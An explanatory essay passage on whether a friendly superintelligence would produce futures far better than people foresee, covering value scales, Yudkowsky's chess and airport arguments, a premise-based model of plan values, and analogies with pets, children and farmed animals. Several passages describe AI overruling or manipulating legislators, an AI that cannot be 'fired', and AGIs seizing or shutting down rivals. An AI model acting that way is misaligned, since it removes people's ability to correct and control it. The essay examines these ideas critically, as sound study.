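| Bounded above and below | 0.8 | −1 |
| Bounded above only | 0.8 | −10,000 |

The average value of a common-sense utopia is about 0.53, which would make it mostly great. But calculating this average requires assuming that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject that assumption because it means taking a view less seriously when there is more at stake, which seems strange. For example, astronomers discovered around the 1920s that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, the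 discovery should have made people give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its earlier weight.

The choice of view can also decide which plan is better. Suppose a cautious plan has a 90 percent chance of a common-sense utopia, with 5 percent each for the best feasible future and extinction. An ambitious plan has a 70 percent chance of the best feasible future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of the worst feasible future. With the numbers in the table, the plans come out as follows:

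| View | Cautious plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|
| No bounds | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Bounded above and below | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Bounded above only | 0.77 | −999.3 |

Two people can agree on the probability of every outcome and still disagree about whether to accept a safe, pleasant future or risk it for a better one.

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) is a newer proposal that bounds value for a different reason. MacAskill, who developed it with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, compares all possible kinds of experience to a colour wheel in the dark. Each good experience lights up a small patch, and similar experiences brighten the same patch, but by less and less once there are a great many of them. A universe that endlessly repeats the single best experience would leave most of the wheel dark, so a top score requires a huge variety of good lives as well as a large number.

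The view fits the common feeling that a universe of identical blissful minds would be missing something. But it also implies that if a great many people have already suffered a certain kind of torture, one more victim adds almost nothing to the badness of the world, although the torture is just as bad for that victim. MacAskill acknowledges that the view's implications for some very bad worlds are hard to accept.

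### Grading Long Earth

Long Earth uses one star system out of about 10^22, and only for a million years, although many stars shine for billions. The table shows how it does on each scale, assuming that people alive now also fare well.

| Scale | On a linear view | With a low upper bound on value |
|---|---|---|
| Moorhouse and MacAskill | Almost 0 | Perhaps mostly great |
| Soares and Bensinger | Conscious meh | Usually still conscious meh |
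| Yudkowsky | Not okay | Probably okay |
| Bostrom | Existential catastrophe | Probably OK |
| AI Impacts | Probably "extremely good" | Probably "extremely good" |

If value is counted linearly, humanity would lose nearly all of its potential by never settling the rest of the universe. On Bostrom's scale, even a million happy years on Earth would then count as an existential catastrophe.

Long Earth gets a low grade on Soares and Bensinger's scale even if value has an upper bound. To be graded "pretty good", it would have to be at least as good as a whole universe of fairly happy people. On any view that adds up good lives, the full universe is better, even if only slightly. Someone who cares more about how good lives are than how many there are could give Long Earth a higher grade, because its people are thriving rather than just fairly happy. One could also argue for a grade as low as "unconscious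 meh", since one inhabited planet is very little conscious experience for a whole universe.

In MacAskill's model, Long Earth most naturally counts as survival with almost no flourishing. But he defines Surviving as avoiding a future of roughly zero value, and on a linear view Long Earth has roughly zero value, so it would not count as Surviving. Either way, it contributes almost nothing to the expected value of the future.

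The survey categories come closest to how most people would react. Someone who hears that AI will probably lead to an "extremely good" future should therefore ask whether Long Earth would qualify.

### Convergence and compromise

Forethought compares reaching a near-best future to sailing to a small, distant island. The crew could get there if everyone agreed on the right course and wanted to follow it, or if a few of them knew the way and could make a deal with the rest.

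Superintelligent advisers might bring people's moral views together by correcting factual mistakes and bad reasoning. But much of today's agreement is about things like health and money, which are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, differences in values that have little effect today may lead people to want very different things.

People may also ignore good advice. You would probably buy your partner a birthday present even if you suspected that, after countless years of ethical reflection, you would no longer spend money on one. Great wealth doesn't seem to change this tendency much, since billionaires give away only about 6 percent of what their fortunes could earn each year.

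Forethought doubts that convergence is likely, whether or not there are objective moral truths. If such truths exist, they may seem so alien that people won't want to act on them. If they don't exist, nothing obvious would pull people with different starting points towards exactly the same view.

Compromise looks more promising. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, and a minority wants as much happiness as possible across the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other 20 billion or so galaxies. Both would get nearly everything they wanted, because the majority is easy to satisfy. But if two groups each value every extra galaxy as much as the last, and want to fill them all with different things, an equal split may leave each with about half of what it wanted.

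Deals also create opportunities for threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could threaten to mistreat many of them unless he hands over some of his galaxies. On views that give a lot of weight to suffering, carrying out even a few threats could cancel most of the future's value. A small group with all the power would be another obstacle, because it might not include anyone with the right moral view.

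MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1 percent of its potential value. Some of these arguments led him to raise his estimate to around 10 percent, and he lowered it to between 5 and 10 percent after examining them more closely. These are personal judgements, but they show how much depends on whether people can make good deals with each other.

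One reader of the essays doubted that society should aim for a eutopia at all. This reader wants people to reshape institutions, technology and even their own moral psychology to make society better. The reader accepts that this would probably never produce a eutopia, but thinks that aiming for one would probably fail too. Someone with a linear view could reply that the improved society might still be worth almost nothing compared with a eutopia. Someone who compares the future with the present would be much happier with the improved society.

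## The argument that results would exceed what people foresee

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky explains that you can sometimes be confident about where a process will end without being able to predict any of its steps. This makes it less strange than it sounds to predict that a friendly AI would produce results beyond anything anyone can foresee.

### The drive to the airport

Yudkowsky imagines a local friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He has no idea which way the friend will go at each junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived across town and took a completely different route.

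People usually predict the future by starting from the present. To work out where Mars will be next year, an astronomer needs to know where it is now and how it moves. But Yudkowsky can predict that a friend driving him to the airport will get him there without even knowing where the car starts, if he knows that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city.

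Yudkowsky is a weak chess player, so he would guess the same next move whether the player was Garry Kasparov or a lesser grandmaster, whom he calls Mr G. His belief that Kasparov is better is a prediction that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions that count as wins for Kasparov. He can infer very little from this about where the pieces will be, but a draw or a win for Mr G would count against his belief.

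Someone with no idea how to cure a disease could likewise predict that a friendly superintelligence will cure it, if a cure is possible. But we trust Kasparov and the friend partly because of their track records. Kasparov had beaten almost everyone, and the friend has presumably found the airport before. A superintelligence has no track record, so confidence in its results has to come from assuming it is capable enough.

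### Coins, pinballs and an imitation Kasparov

One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that coins are predictable in the same way. Nobody can predict a single fair toss, but 1,000 tosses have about a 95 percent chance of producing between 469 and 531 heads. A pinball machine raises the same difficulty. Nobody can predict the ball's path, yet gravity, which isn't intelligent, brings it to the hole at the bottom.

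One reply is to add an obstacle. If you block the hole, the ball stops against the block because it can't roll uphill to get round it, whereas the friend takes another road if the main one is closed. A thermostat passes an easy version of this test, since it keeps a room at 20 degrees on both warm and cold days, although nobody can say exactly when the heating will come on. So the test detects steering towards a goal, which doesn't take much intelligence. A more intelligent system can get round more kinds of obstacle, including some that a thermostat can't, such as a broken window in January.

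Yudkowsky gives a subtler reply in *Expected Creative Surprises*. Suppose he estimates, at each position in a chess game, how likely Kasparov is to make each possible move. A computer then picks its moves at random using those probabilities, so if he gives an odd-looking move a 1 percent chance, the computer makes it 1 percent of the time.

He now makes the same prediction about either opponent's next move, but he expects to lose to Kasparov and beat the computer easily. If Kasparov makes a move that looks terrible, he has probably noticed something, such as a way to win by giving up his queen, whereas a move by the computer that looks terrible probably is.

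This is where chess differs from the coins. If you know the chance of heads on each toss, you can work out roughly how many heads to expect. Yudkowsky's probabilities for each move don't tell him who will win, since they are the same for both opponents. He also has to know that Kasparov is trying to win and is good at it. (A perfect reasoner could work out where every possible move would lead, and so wouldn't be in this position.)

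*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, applies the same reasoning to Deep Blue. The program picks the move it calculates is most likely to win. If it picks one you thought unlikely, it must have rated that move above your favourite and all the others. The surprising move is probably better than you realised, because even if your favourite was worse than you thought, that wouldn't explain why the surprising move also beat every other move.

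Arbital adds that this reasoning can fail in simple settings. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so even a superintelligence couldn't play it better. People who expect friendly AI to surpass human plans are assuming that curing diseases or running an economy is more like chess, where it is possible to play better than humans do.

### Knowing what the system is aiming for

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the airport style of prediction leaves out the hard part. They discuss AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. You don't need to predict its next move, the reasoning goes, if you know that the move will bring it closer to winning. But you do need to know what the system is trying to do. They consider three things that its utility function might be:

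- *A summary of how the system behaves.* Saying that rabbits want carrots might just mean that they tend to eat them. In that case, you can't learn what an AI wants without first predicting what it will do.
- *Something it learned in training.* A robot that has learned to find the red square in a maze might really have learned to like red floors. Give it some red paint, and it may paint the ground.
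- *Something programmers wrote into it.* Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that knowing this would solve the problem, but they regard it as a fantasy for the kinds of system most likely to lead to AGI.

This is a good objection to anyone who promises wonderful results from a particular machine. It is weaker against the conditional claim, which assumes that the system has a good goal. The first item is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because past behaviour is evidence about future behaviour, and people use such evidence to learn what their friends want.

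They also suspect that nobody could ever reliably predict whether a highly intelligent system will be safe. They argue that no intelligent system can know for certain what it will decide before it has thought the matter through. If a simple procedure could predict whether an AI's decisions would be safe, the AI could run it on itself and know the result early, so no such procedure can exist.

But the passenger in the car didn't need certainty. People also often know something about a decision they haven't made yet. A woman who can't choose between pasta and ratatouille for dinner can be very confident she won't decide to poison her guests.

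### The argument in numbered premises

The claim that a friendly AI would do better than people can foresee starts from four premises:

1. *Goal.* What the system actually aims for matches what is good.
2. *Choice.* By that standard, it chooses at least as well as people could.
3. *Options.* It can find plans that people can't.
4. *Power.* It can carry out the plan it chooses.

Suppose a town wants protection from floods, and its engineers have come up with three plans, worth 20, 35 and 50. If the assumptions about goal, choice and power all hold, a friendly system will do at least as well as the plan worth 50, because it could use that plan.

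Adding numbers to a list can't lower the highest number, but it may not raise it either. If the system thinks of 997 more plans, all worth less than 50, the town still gets the plan worth 50. If the best new plan is worth 51, the town gains one point. The options premise is true in both cases, but neither result is far better than people foresaw.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* argues that an AI may come up with plans nobody would have predicted, even if it is less competent than people overall, just because it searches in places that people find hard to search. Such plans are not always good.

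To conclude that the results would be *far* better, we need another premise:

5. *Spread.* Some of the plans that people can't find are far better than the best plan they can find, and the system can find at least one of them.

This premise is as much about the world and what counts as valuable as it is about the system. Greater intelligence helps the system find great plans only if such plans exist.

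### How much a longer search is worth

A simple model shows why the spread premise matters. Suppose people can think of 10 plans and the system can think of 1,000. Each plan's value is an independent random draw, and both people and the system know each plan's value exactly. How much better the system's best plan is likely to be than people's best plan then depends on how widely the values are spread.

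If values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the average value of the best of *n* plans is:

100 × n / (n + 1)

People's best plan is worth about 90.9 on average, and the system's about 99.9. The system considers a hundred times as many plans and improves the result by about 10 percent. Even a perfect system could gain only another 0.1.

Now suppose the values of plans follow a Pareto distribution, which economists use to describe large fortunes. Most values are small and a few are enormous. With a minimum of 1 and an exponent of 2, the chance that a plan is worth more than *x* is 1/x². About 1 plan in 100 is worth more than 10, and about 1 in 10,000 is worth more than 100. For large *n*, the best of *n* plans is worth about √(π × n) on average.

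| Plans considered | Even spread from 0 to 100 | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2 |
| 10 | 90.9 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999 | 1,772 |

The system's best plan is now about ten times as good as people's best plan, and it would be about 300 times as good if the system could consider a million plans. The second column differs from the first only in how value is spread over the plans, not in how intelligent the system is.

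Rare, very valuable plans pull up the Pareto averages. Half the time, the best of 1,000 plans is worth less than 38, and the best of 10 is worth less than 3.9. With an exponent of 3, which makes very valuable plans rarer, the averages are about 3 for 10 plans and 13.5 for 1,000, so the system does less than five times as well on average.

It is also generous to assume that the plans are independent. If the 1,000 plans are really 10 basic ideas with 100 versions of each, and all versions of an idea are equally good, then the best plan is worth 5.7 on average, the same as with only 10 plans. An AI that learned most of what it knows from human writing might produce many versions of the same few ideas.

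Nobody knows which pattern fits the plans open to humanity, and the answer depends partly on ethics. On the scale with an upper bound described earlier, where an amount of good *x* has a value of x / (x + 1), an outcome with 5.7 units of good is worth 0.85 and one with 56 units is worth 0.98. The second outcome is therefore about 15 percent better on that scale, but about ten times better if value is proportional to the amount of good.

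### Can you expect to be pleasantly surprised?

Suppose Anna says she expects her holiday to be a 6 out of 10, and also expects it to turn out better than she expects. If she thinks it will be an 8 on average, then her forecast is 8, and she was wrong to report it as 6.

The general rule is the conservation of expected evidence. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* states it as the principle that your present belief should equal the average of what you expect to believe later. It holds for chess as well. Suppose you give Deep Blue a 90 percent chance of winning, and there is a 20 percent chance that its next move will surprise you and raise your estimate to 98 percent. If it makes an ordinary move instead, your estimate should drop to 88 percent, because:

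0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 88% = 90%

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes some limits that follow from this rule. You should never think it more than 50 percent likely that your probability for something will later double, or more than 10 percent likely that it will rise tenfold. A similar limit applies to how good the future will be. If its value V can't be negative, then for any number *k* above 1:

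P(V ≥ k × EV) ≤ 1/k

So a person can coherently assign at most a 10 percent chance to the future being ten times as good as they expect.

A forecaster can still think that a pleasant surprise is *likely*. Suppose a plan has a 95 percent chance of an outcome worth 100 and a 5 percent chance of a disaster worth −900. Its expected value is 95 − 45 = 50. If that is the forecast, the outcome will be 50 points better than forecast in 19 cases out of 20 and 950 points worse in the other, so the surprises average out to zero.

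A person can also coherently think that *other* people are too pessimistic. Some writers may mean this when they claim that friendly AI would be far better than people now expect. But that claim stops being true once people believe it and raise their forecasts.

A version of the claim that holds up better is that the results would be better than the best outcome anyone can *describe*. If you let a very good chef decide what to cook, you may expect a meal better than anything you would have thought of ordering. You can already expect to enjoy it a great deal and still be surprised by the dish. Similarly, if the best future that people can describe is worth 100, someone can coherently expect a friendly AI to produce one worth 150.

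Soares, who is otherwise very hopeful about friendly superintelligence, thinks some people exaggerate how unimaginable the future would be. He thinks there is a decent chance that he would recognise a near-ideal future in outline, as a huge number of minds enjoying themselves, even if he could not follow the details. An ancient Roman might not have recognised even that much. If Soares is right, people can already roughly describe the best futures, and mostly lack the ability to bring them about.

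### Rivals and opponents

Each premise can fail, and the goal premise can fail in so many ways that it needs its own section. The power premise can fail when the AI faces opposition. Yudkowsky expects Kasparov to beat Mr G because Kasparov is the better player. If they were equally good, knowing that both want to win wouldn't tell you who would.

Suppose a friendly AGI would bring about a future worth 100 if nobody interfered, but a rival AGI of equal ability wants a future worth 0. If each has an even chance of getting its way, the expected value is 50. Suppose also that people had a plan worth 60 before either system existed. Comparing 50 with 60 would understate the friendly AGI's contribution, because people would also have to defeat the rival to carry out their plan. If they had only a 1 percent chance of doing so by themselves, their plan would now have an expected value of 0.6.

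A friendly system might arrive first and prevent hostile rivals from appearing. Soares has essentially this in mind for one of the first AGIs, which would restrict the spread of the technology so that people have as much time as they need to learn how to aim such systems at more ambitious goals. A friendly system would probably be better than people at noticing that somebody was building a rival, at least if it had become superintelligent by then. An AGI only as capable as a person would have much less of an advantage.

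Friendliness can also be a handicap in a conflict, because a friendly system would presumably refuse to use most methods like lying and killing, which a hostile system can use whenever they help. Greater skill can make up for this to some extent. For example, the chess engine LeelaPieceOdds is designed to beat people after starting one or more pieces down. It can do this because its opponents are so much weaker, and it would probably lose to an equally strong engine if it started with a similar handicap.

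Two equally powerful systems might also make a deal. Soares expects humans with friendly AI to trade with advanced aliens rather than fight them, because he doubts that either side could easily destroy the other. This reasoning is less reassuring for two AGIs on the same planet, where a small lead might be enough for one to shut down the other's computers. That would give both a reason to attack early.

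People could also prevent a good outcome. Forethought thinks people should prepare for dangers besides misaligned AI, including a *human takeover*. If a small group seizes control of an aligned system's computers, the system may still aim for what is good for everyone but be unable to act on it. If it helps the group instead, it has stopped aiming for what is good, and the goal premise is false.

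Ordinary disagreement can have a similar but milder effect. A friendly AI might work out a tax system that would leave nearly everyone better off, and parliament might vote it down. The AI could persuade some of the opponents, but an AI that manipulated or overruled them would be hard to call friendly. It may therefore have to settle for the best plan that people will accept.

### Diminishing returns to intelligence

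Perhaps people can already get most of the benefits that intelligence can bring. If so, the system may find many new plans, but few will be much better than existing ones, as in the evenly spread example above.

Physics sets some limits of this kind. AI Impacts calculated how far ahead anyone could predict the path of a pinball bouncing between disks. An initial error the size of an atom grows to the size of the disks after 12 bounces, and nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than that. So if the result depended on the thirteenth bounce, no amount of intelligence would help a player who could only choose how to launch the ball. A player with flippers could keep correcting the ball's path. Similarly, a friendly AI's success would depend partly on how often it could observe the results and change its plans.

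Shortages of other things also limit progress. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the writer Magnus Vinding points out that even very capable technology companies are only a small part of the world economy they depend on. He thinks some predictions of explosive AI progress assume that human software engineers are by far the main bottleneck. If hardware production or energy limits progress more, replacing the engineers with cleverer AI will achieve less than predicted.

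Suppose a country has enough bricks for 10,000 houses. An architect who works a thousand times faster doesn't increase that number. An architect who finds a design that needs half as many bricks makes 20,000 houses possible, and one who finds a good substitute for bricks could allow even more. Intelligence can ease a bottleneck, but the gain may be much smaller than the improvement in intelligence.

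Diminishing returns can still add up to a large gain. In the Pareto example, the best of the first 10 plans is worth 5.7, or about 0.57 per plan considered. The next 990 plans raise that value by about 50, or only 0.05 per plan, but the final result is ten times better. To refute the spread premise, a critic would have to show that the total gain is small, for example because people are already close to a ceiling.

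The objection is probably right about some fields and wrong about others. People may already be close to the best possible bicycle, but they are clearly not close to the best possible treatment for dementia. The objection's overall strength depends on how much the future would gain from fields with plenty of room for improvement.

### A system that leaves choices to people

A friendly AI might also choose to achieve less than it could. Soares considers it entirely plausible that an aligned AGI would set up some guardrails for humanity and then hand many of the decisions about the future back to people.

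Suppose the system could create a future worth 100 by making all the decisions itself. If it lets people decide instead, they will choose a future worth 60, not counting any value in having chosen it. Someone who values the choosing at 15 would put the second future at 75 and think the system had wasted an opportunity, while someone who values it at 50 would put that future at 110 and think the system had done the right thing.

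If the goal premise is true, the system will leave a choice to people only when that is better by the correct standard. People who think it has achieved too little must then be using a different standard or be wrong about the facts. The conclusion that the result would be at least as good as the best human plan still holds, but people who hoped for a quick cure for everything will find it less reassuring.

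Letting people approve or reject each plan also weakens the options premise. The claim that results would go beyond what people can describe depends on plans that people couldn't have found, and people may reject plans they don't understand. They would have good reason to, since an unfriendly system could propose plans that are just as hard to understand.

But people can choose something sensibly without being able to invent it. Patients agree to operations they could never have devised, after a surgeon has explained the risks and they have seen how earlier patients did. A friendly AI could introduce changes gradually and let people try them first. Progress would be slower, and some very good futures might always be too strange for anyone to agree to, but the results could still be far better than people's own best plans would have produced.

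### Why Soares ranks friendly superintelligence so highly

Soares accepts something like the spread premise. He guesses, for several reasons, that the future would be orders of magnitude worse if humanity permanently gave up on superintelligence than if it made full use of an aligned one.

One argument concerns the limits of human brains. People can keep fewer than ten things in working memory, while a superintelligence might consider millions of complex thoughts at once and see how they are related. Soares thinks that what the future should look like is a subtle and important question, and that people would surely answer it better with reliable help from a superintelligence. He argues that greater intelligence can make the difference between finding a solution quickly and never finding it.

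A large working memory would help with designing a fusion reactor, but it is less obvious how much it would help with deciding what the future should be like. If the answer depends on what people would want after careful thought, part of the work may be living in new ways and finding out whether they like it. People also work around the limits of their memories with paper, computers and other people. Soares admits that an absurdly large number of ordinary humans, working together very slowly and in just the right way, could probably do a decent amount of what a superintelligence would do.

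He also thinks that keeping human intelligence at its present level would rule out most possible kinds of mind, and with them a huge share of the future's potential value. This is plausible if much better minds and experiences are possible. But the claim applies the spread premise to minds instead of plans, so it can't serve as independent support for that premise.

His remaining reason is that without superintelligence humans would probably lose their part of the universe to aliens, or to an AI built by aliens. He infers that aliens exist from how early humans appeared. If intelligent life were very rare, humans could have appeared at almost any time when the chemistry was suitable. If it is common, expanding civilisations will eventually take all the resources, so new species can arise only early on. Humans seem to be early, perhaps within about a billion years of when life first became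 possible.

Soares calls this at least weak to moderate evidence, although it rests on a single species. The same reasoning leads him to expect the nearest aliens to be more than 100 million light years away. Even if he is right about them, they matter mainly to people who care what happens over very long periods, and can be ignored by someone who wants the next million years to go well.

The aliens also do a lot of work in his numbers. He gave separate odds for a world in which humans never build a superintelligence and never lose control to aliens. Converted to percentages, they are:

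| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Strong utopia | 14% |
| Weak utopia | 68% |
| Pretty good | 3% |
| Conscious meh | 7% |
| Unconscious meh | 7% |
| Weak dystopia | 1% |

So Soares gives unaided humans about an 82 percent chance of some kind of utopia, provided that nobody overpowers them. He gives an ideally directed superintelligence 100 percent, a much smaller gap than his talk of orders of magnitude might suggest. His percentages are consistent with that talk if a typical weak utopia has only a tiny fraction of the value of a strong one, which his definitions allow. But anyone who puts a low upper bound on value would see little difference between the two utopias, and would then have much less reason to prefer superintelligence.

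"Unaided" in this comparison means without advanced AI of any kind and without any radical improvement in human intelligence. Soares considers this so unrealistic that he imagines someone outside the universe repeatedly preventing people from using the technology. He notes that the result depends heavily on how much help one allows. People who used narrow AI systems for medicine and engineering, and slowly became wiser and better organised, might achieve much of what he hopes for. He doesn't estimate how far a friendly superintelligence would outperform them.

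## Analogies with animals, children and earlier humans

People often look for evidence of how a superintelligence would treat them in cases where one party was far more capable than another. A dog benefits from a rabies vaccine even though it has no idea what a vaccine is. A friendly AI might similarly help people in ways they could never have thought to ask for.

How much such a comparison supports the claim depends on who held the expectation, whose goals the more capable party served, what happened, and whether the less capable party would call the result good. Short versions of the comparison leave these details out.

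### Pets

The pet analogy is older than AI research. In *Darwin among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Samuel Butler predicted that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought people would probably be better off that way than in their "present wild state". In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that computers might take control and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) starts from that remark.

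A dog taken to the vet for a rabies vaccination experiences a car ride, a strange smell and a needle. It can't know that the vaccine protects it from a disease that is nearly always fatal once symptoms appear. Thinking faster wouldn't help it much. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and doubts that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight.

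But the dog had no expectations about its health that the vet could exceed. Only its owner compares life with and without the vaccine. People, by contrast, can already name many of the things they hope a friendly AI would do, such as curing dementia.

Owners also have goals besides their dogs' welfare. Vets neuter most pet dogs in the United States, partly for the animals' health and partly because owners don't want puppies, and the dogs have no say in it. Breeders gave pugs flat faces because people find them appealing, and many pugs struggle to breathe as a result, even though their owners may adore them. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How Might an Alignment Attractor Look like?* warns that an AI could value humans and still value some other arrangement of matter more. This is roughly the problem with pug breeders, who like dogs but care more about the flat face than about easy breathing.

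Most pet dogs seem content, which is some evidence that their lives are good. But this evidence is weaker because people have spent thousands of years breeding dogs that enjoy human company. If a machine had shaped people's wants, their contentment would be weaker evidence for the same reason.

Sparrow objects that "the pets of kind owners are still pets". He borrows a test from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who says free citizens can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects that people would instead try to please a superintelligence, as cats and dogs try to please whoever feeds them.

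Depending on an owner's goodwill seems a much bigger loss for a person than for a dog, because a dog has no long-term plans that a change in the owner's mood could ruin. The pet analogy leaves out this loss. It also leaves out a possible benefit, since a friendly AI might be able to make people far more capable than they are now, whereas a dog can never become an owner. Vinge writes that a world of "benevolent gods" would be wonderful, though one of his wishes might be to become one of them.

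### Children

A child is a better comparison in this respect, because children do grow up. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec called future AIs humanity's "mind children", with people as the parents. Geoffrey Hinton has more recently proposed the reverse, with AIs as the mothers and people as the babies (Fortune, 2025). According to another Fortune article (2025), he wants developers to give AI something like a mother's care for her baby, because that is the only model he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

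A baby controls its mother only in a loose sense. Its crying gets her out of bed, but she decides whether it needs milk or a doctor. A baby that could give orders would probably refuse injections. Its mother protects it through friendly motives rather than obedience, since she wants it to be well and mostly knows how to bring that about.

A TechCentral.ie column calls Hinton's mother metaphor sexist because it assumes that care is feminine. The column also quotes his reason for preferring mothers to assistants, which is that "you can't fire your mother". An AI that can't be fired is reassuring if the danger is a foolish user who switches off a safeguard, but less so if the AI itself is wrong.

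Loving parents have sometimes been badly wrong. For several decades after the 1950s, many doctors and childcare books advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. Researchers later found that this greatly increases the risk of sudden infant death, and in several countries such deaths fell by more than half after the advice changed. The parents had good motives and followed expert advice, but they didn't know about the risk.

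Unlike a dog, a child can eventually judge how she was raised. She may scream at a vaccination at two and be glad of it at twenty, but she may also resent the piano lessons, the religion, or having moved house five times. Her judgement isn't fully independent, because her parents helped form the values she judges them by, but many people reject a good deal of how they were raised. Parents also know that their children will judge them and that their authority will end. Until then, courts can remove a child from a violent home.

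In Hinton's analogy, AI is the mother and people are the babies, but there is no obvious way for the babies to grow up. If they never did, they could never judge whether the AI had cared for them well. To provide the reassurance that the child analogy seems to offer, a friendly AI would have to help people understand more over time and leave them able to object.

### Earlier humans

The comparison with earlier humans has the best data. Around 1800, more than 40% of children worldwide died before age five, compared with less than 4% now. Life expectancy at birth has risen from about 30 years to about 73 over the same period.

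Those life expectancy figures don't mean that adults in 1800 usually died at 30. If half of a population dies at 2 and the other half at 60, its life expectancy is:

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 60 = 31

Cutting the early deaths to 4 in 100 raises this to nearly 58, even though people who reach old age live no longer than before. In the real figures too, a large part of the gain came from the survival of children who would once have died.

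The claim that a friendly artificial general intelligence would produce results beyond what people foresee has a parallel in the history of medicine. Any mother in 1800 could have said that she wanted her children to live, but she could not have described the antibiotics or oral rehydration salts that would later save children among her descendants.

Some people even expected more from medicine than it has achieved so far. Benjamin Franklin lost a four-year-old son to smallpox in 1736 and bitterly regretted not having him inoculated. In 1780 he wrote to the chemist Joseph Priestley that science might one day prevent or cure every disease, including old age.

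Yudkowsky's *Eutopia is Scary* (2009) also uses Franklin as its example. It uses "eutopia" loosely to mean a truly good future, without the 90 percent threshold that Moorhouse and MacAskill later gave the word. Yudkowsky thinks Franklin, if brought to the early twenty-first century, would probably agree that life had improved, but would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. People today don't notice how strange their world is, Yudkowsky argues, because they see history as a move from absurd conditions, such as women not having the vote, to normal ones.

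The past looks just as strange to people today. Yudkowsky mentions that setting a cat on fire was popular entertainment in the sixteenth century. He infers that a good future would shock people living now because it was better, not because it had some hidden flaw. He thinks this helps explain why fictional utopias are so dull, since writers try to make them comforting and safe.

To test the idea, he tried to invent a better world in which he himself would be out of place. He included any arguably good change he thought of that offended him. That world has no textbooks, and discussing science in public is rude for the same reason that giving away the end of a film is rude. He loved the idea of science as public knowledge, so he meant this change to be painful. But he began to find the world attractive and to wonder whether textbooks did take the fun out of science.

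He may have changed his mind because the world really was better, or only because people get used to a place if they imagine it for long enough. Yudkowsky himself is wary of the exercise. He calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying non-sequiturs. He thinks the vast majority of possible changes would make things worse, so nearly all the futures that horrify people are not eutopias, though one of them may be.

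By Franklin's own standards, the fall in child deaths is an enormous improvement. Other changes look like progress mainly to people who already hold modern values. A devout villager from 1700 might regard the decline of religion in much of Europe as a catastrophe that no amount of medicine could make up for. If the villager's standard counts, the changes of the last three centuries have been partly good and partly bad.

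The analogy is weakest on whose goals were served, because it doesn't involve a more capable agent looking after a less capable one. The people who developed antibiotics worked for patients of their own time, for money, or out of curiosity, not for Franklin's generation, who had died long before. The history does show that life can become much better than it was, which supports the idea that better plans existed than anyone in 1800 could find.

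### Farmed animals and horses

Butler also wrote in 1863 that people treat cattle and sheep with great kindness on the whole, and that eating meat had added far more to animals' happiness than it had taken away. This argument was stronger then than it is now.

The family dog is an unusually lucky animal, so it is a poor example of how the stronger treat the weaker. People now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens. That is very roughly a hundred for every dog in the world. A typical meat chicken lives for six or seven weeks, often in a shed with tens of thousands of others, and grows so fast that it may struggle to carry its own weight.

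Humans have made farmed animals extremely successful, if success is measured by number or total weight. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, far more than any wild bird species. Cattle, pigs and other livestock mammals weigh about 630 million tonnes in total, compared with roughly 60 million for all wild mammals, including whales. An AI that judged its success by the number or total weight of humans could produce a similar outcome for us.

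Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly because they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. He also noted that they could not eat us. Horses lost that kind of protection when people stopped depending on their work. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in the 1910s, when farms and cities relied on them. By 1960 tractors and lorries had taken over the work, and about 3 million were left. Many of those that remain live well as companions to people who like horses, but there was no longer any economic reason to keep the other 22 million.

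Butler himself did not find his argument reassuring. The letter ends by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine. *Erewhon*, his satirical novel of 1872, repeats the comparison with the horse and the dog and calls the prospect "so dishonourable a future".

### Wild species

People mostly harm wild animals while pursuing other goals. Vinge warned in 1993 that a superintelligent machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the best-known version of the analogy, that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Few people are hostile to gorillas, but farmers want land, and hunters sell the meat.

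Wild land mammals now weigh about 20 million tonnes in total, around a thirtieth as much as livestock mammals. *How Might an Alignment Attractor Look like?* accordingly describes humans as not a great example of an intelligence aligned with animals. A commenter there replies that extinctions go against part of what people value. The commenter argues that a random person given unlimited power probably wouldn't keep driving species extinct, and would be more likely to bring back some dinosaurs.

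Greater power has so far helped people act on both their kindness to animals and their appetites, and the appetites have mattered more for most animals. The mountain gorillas of the Virunga range in central Africa numbered about 250 in the early 1980s. Rangers and vets have since helped bring them back to about 600, a recovery the gorillas could not have planned. But growing wealth has also let people eat more meat.

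Some writers on alignment draw hope from the fact that humans care at least a little about weaker creatures. A few large animal charities together spend more than $100 million a year, which is about a millionth of the world's annual income of over $100 trillion. If an AI with 20 billion galaxies cared about people to the same slight degree, it might leave them 20,000.

Others doubt that an AI that cared slightly about people would do so in a way they would want. A conservationist may protect gorillas as a species but let one die of an infection, because she cares about the species. An AI might similarly preserve humanity but not care what happens to any particular person. It might also grant people's wishes before they are wise enough to choose them. This second worry is easier to answer, since an AI that cared could ask people first and stop if they disliked the result. But asking is less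 useful if people's preferences change with every step.

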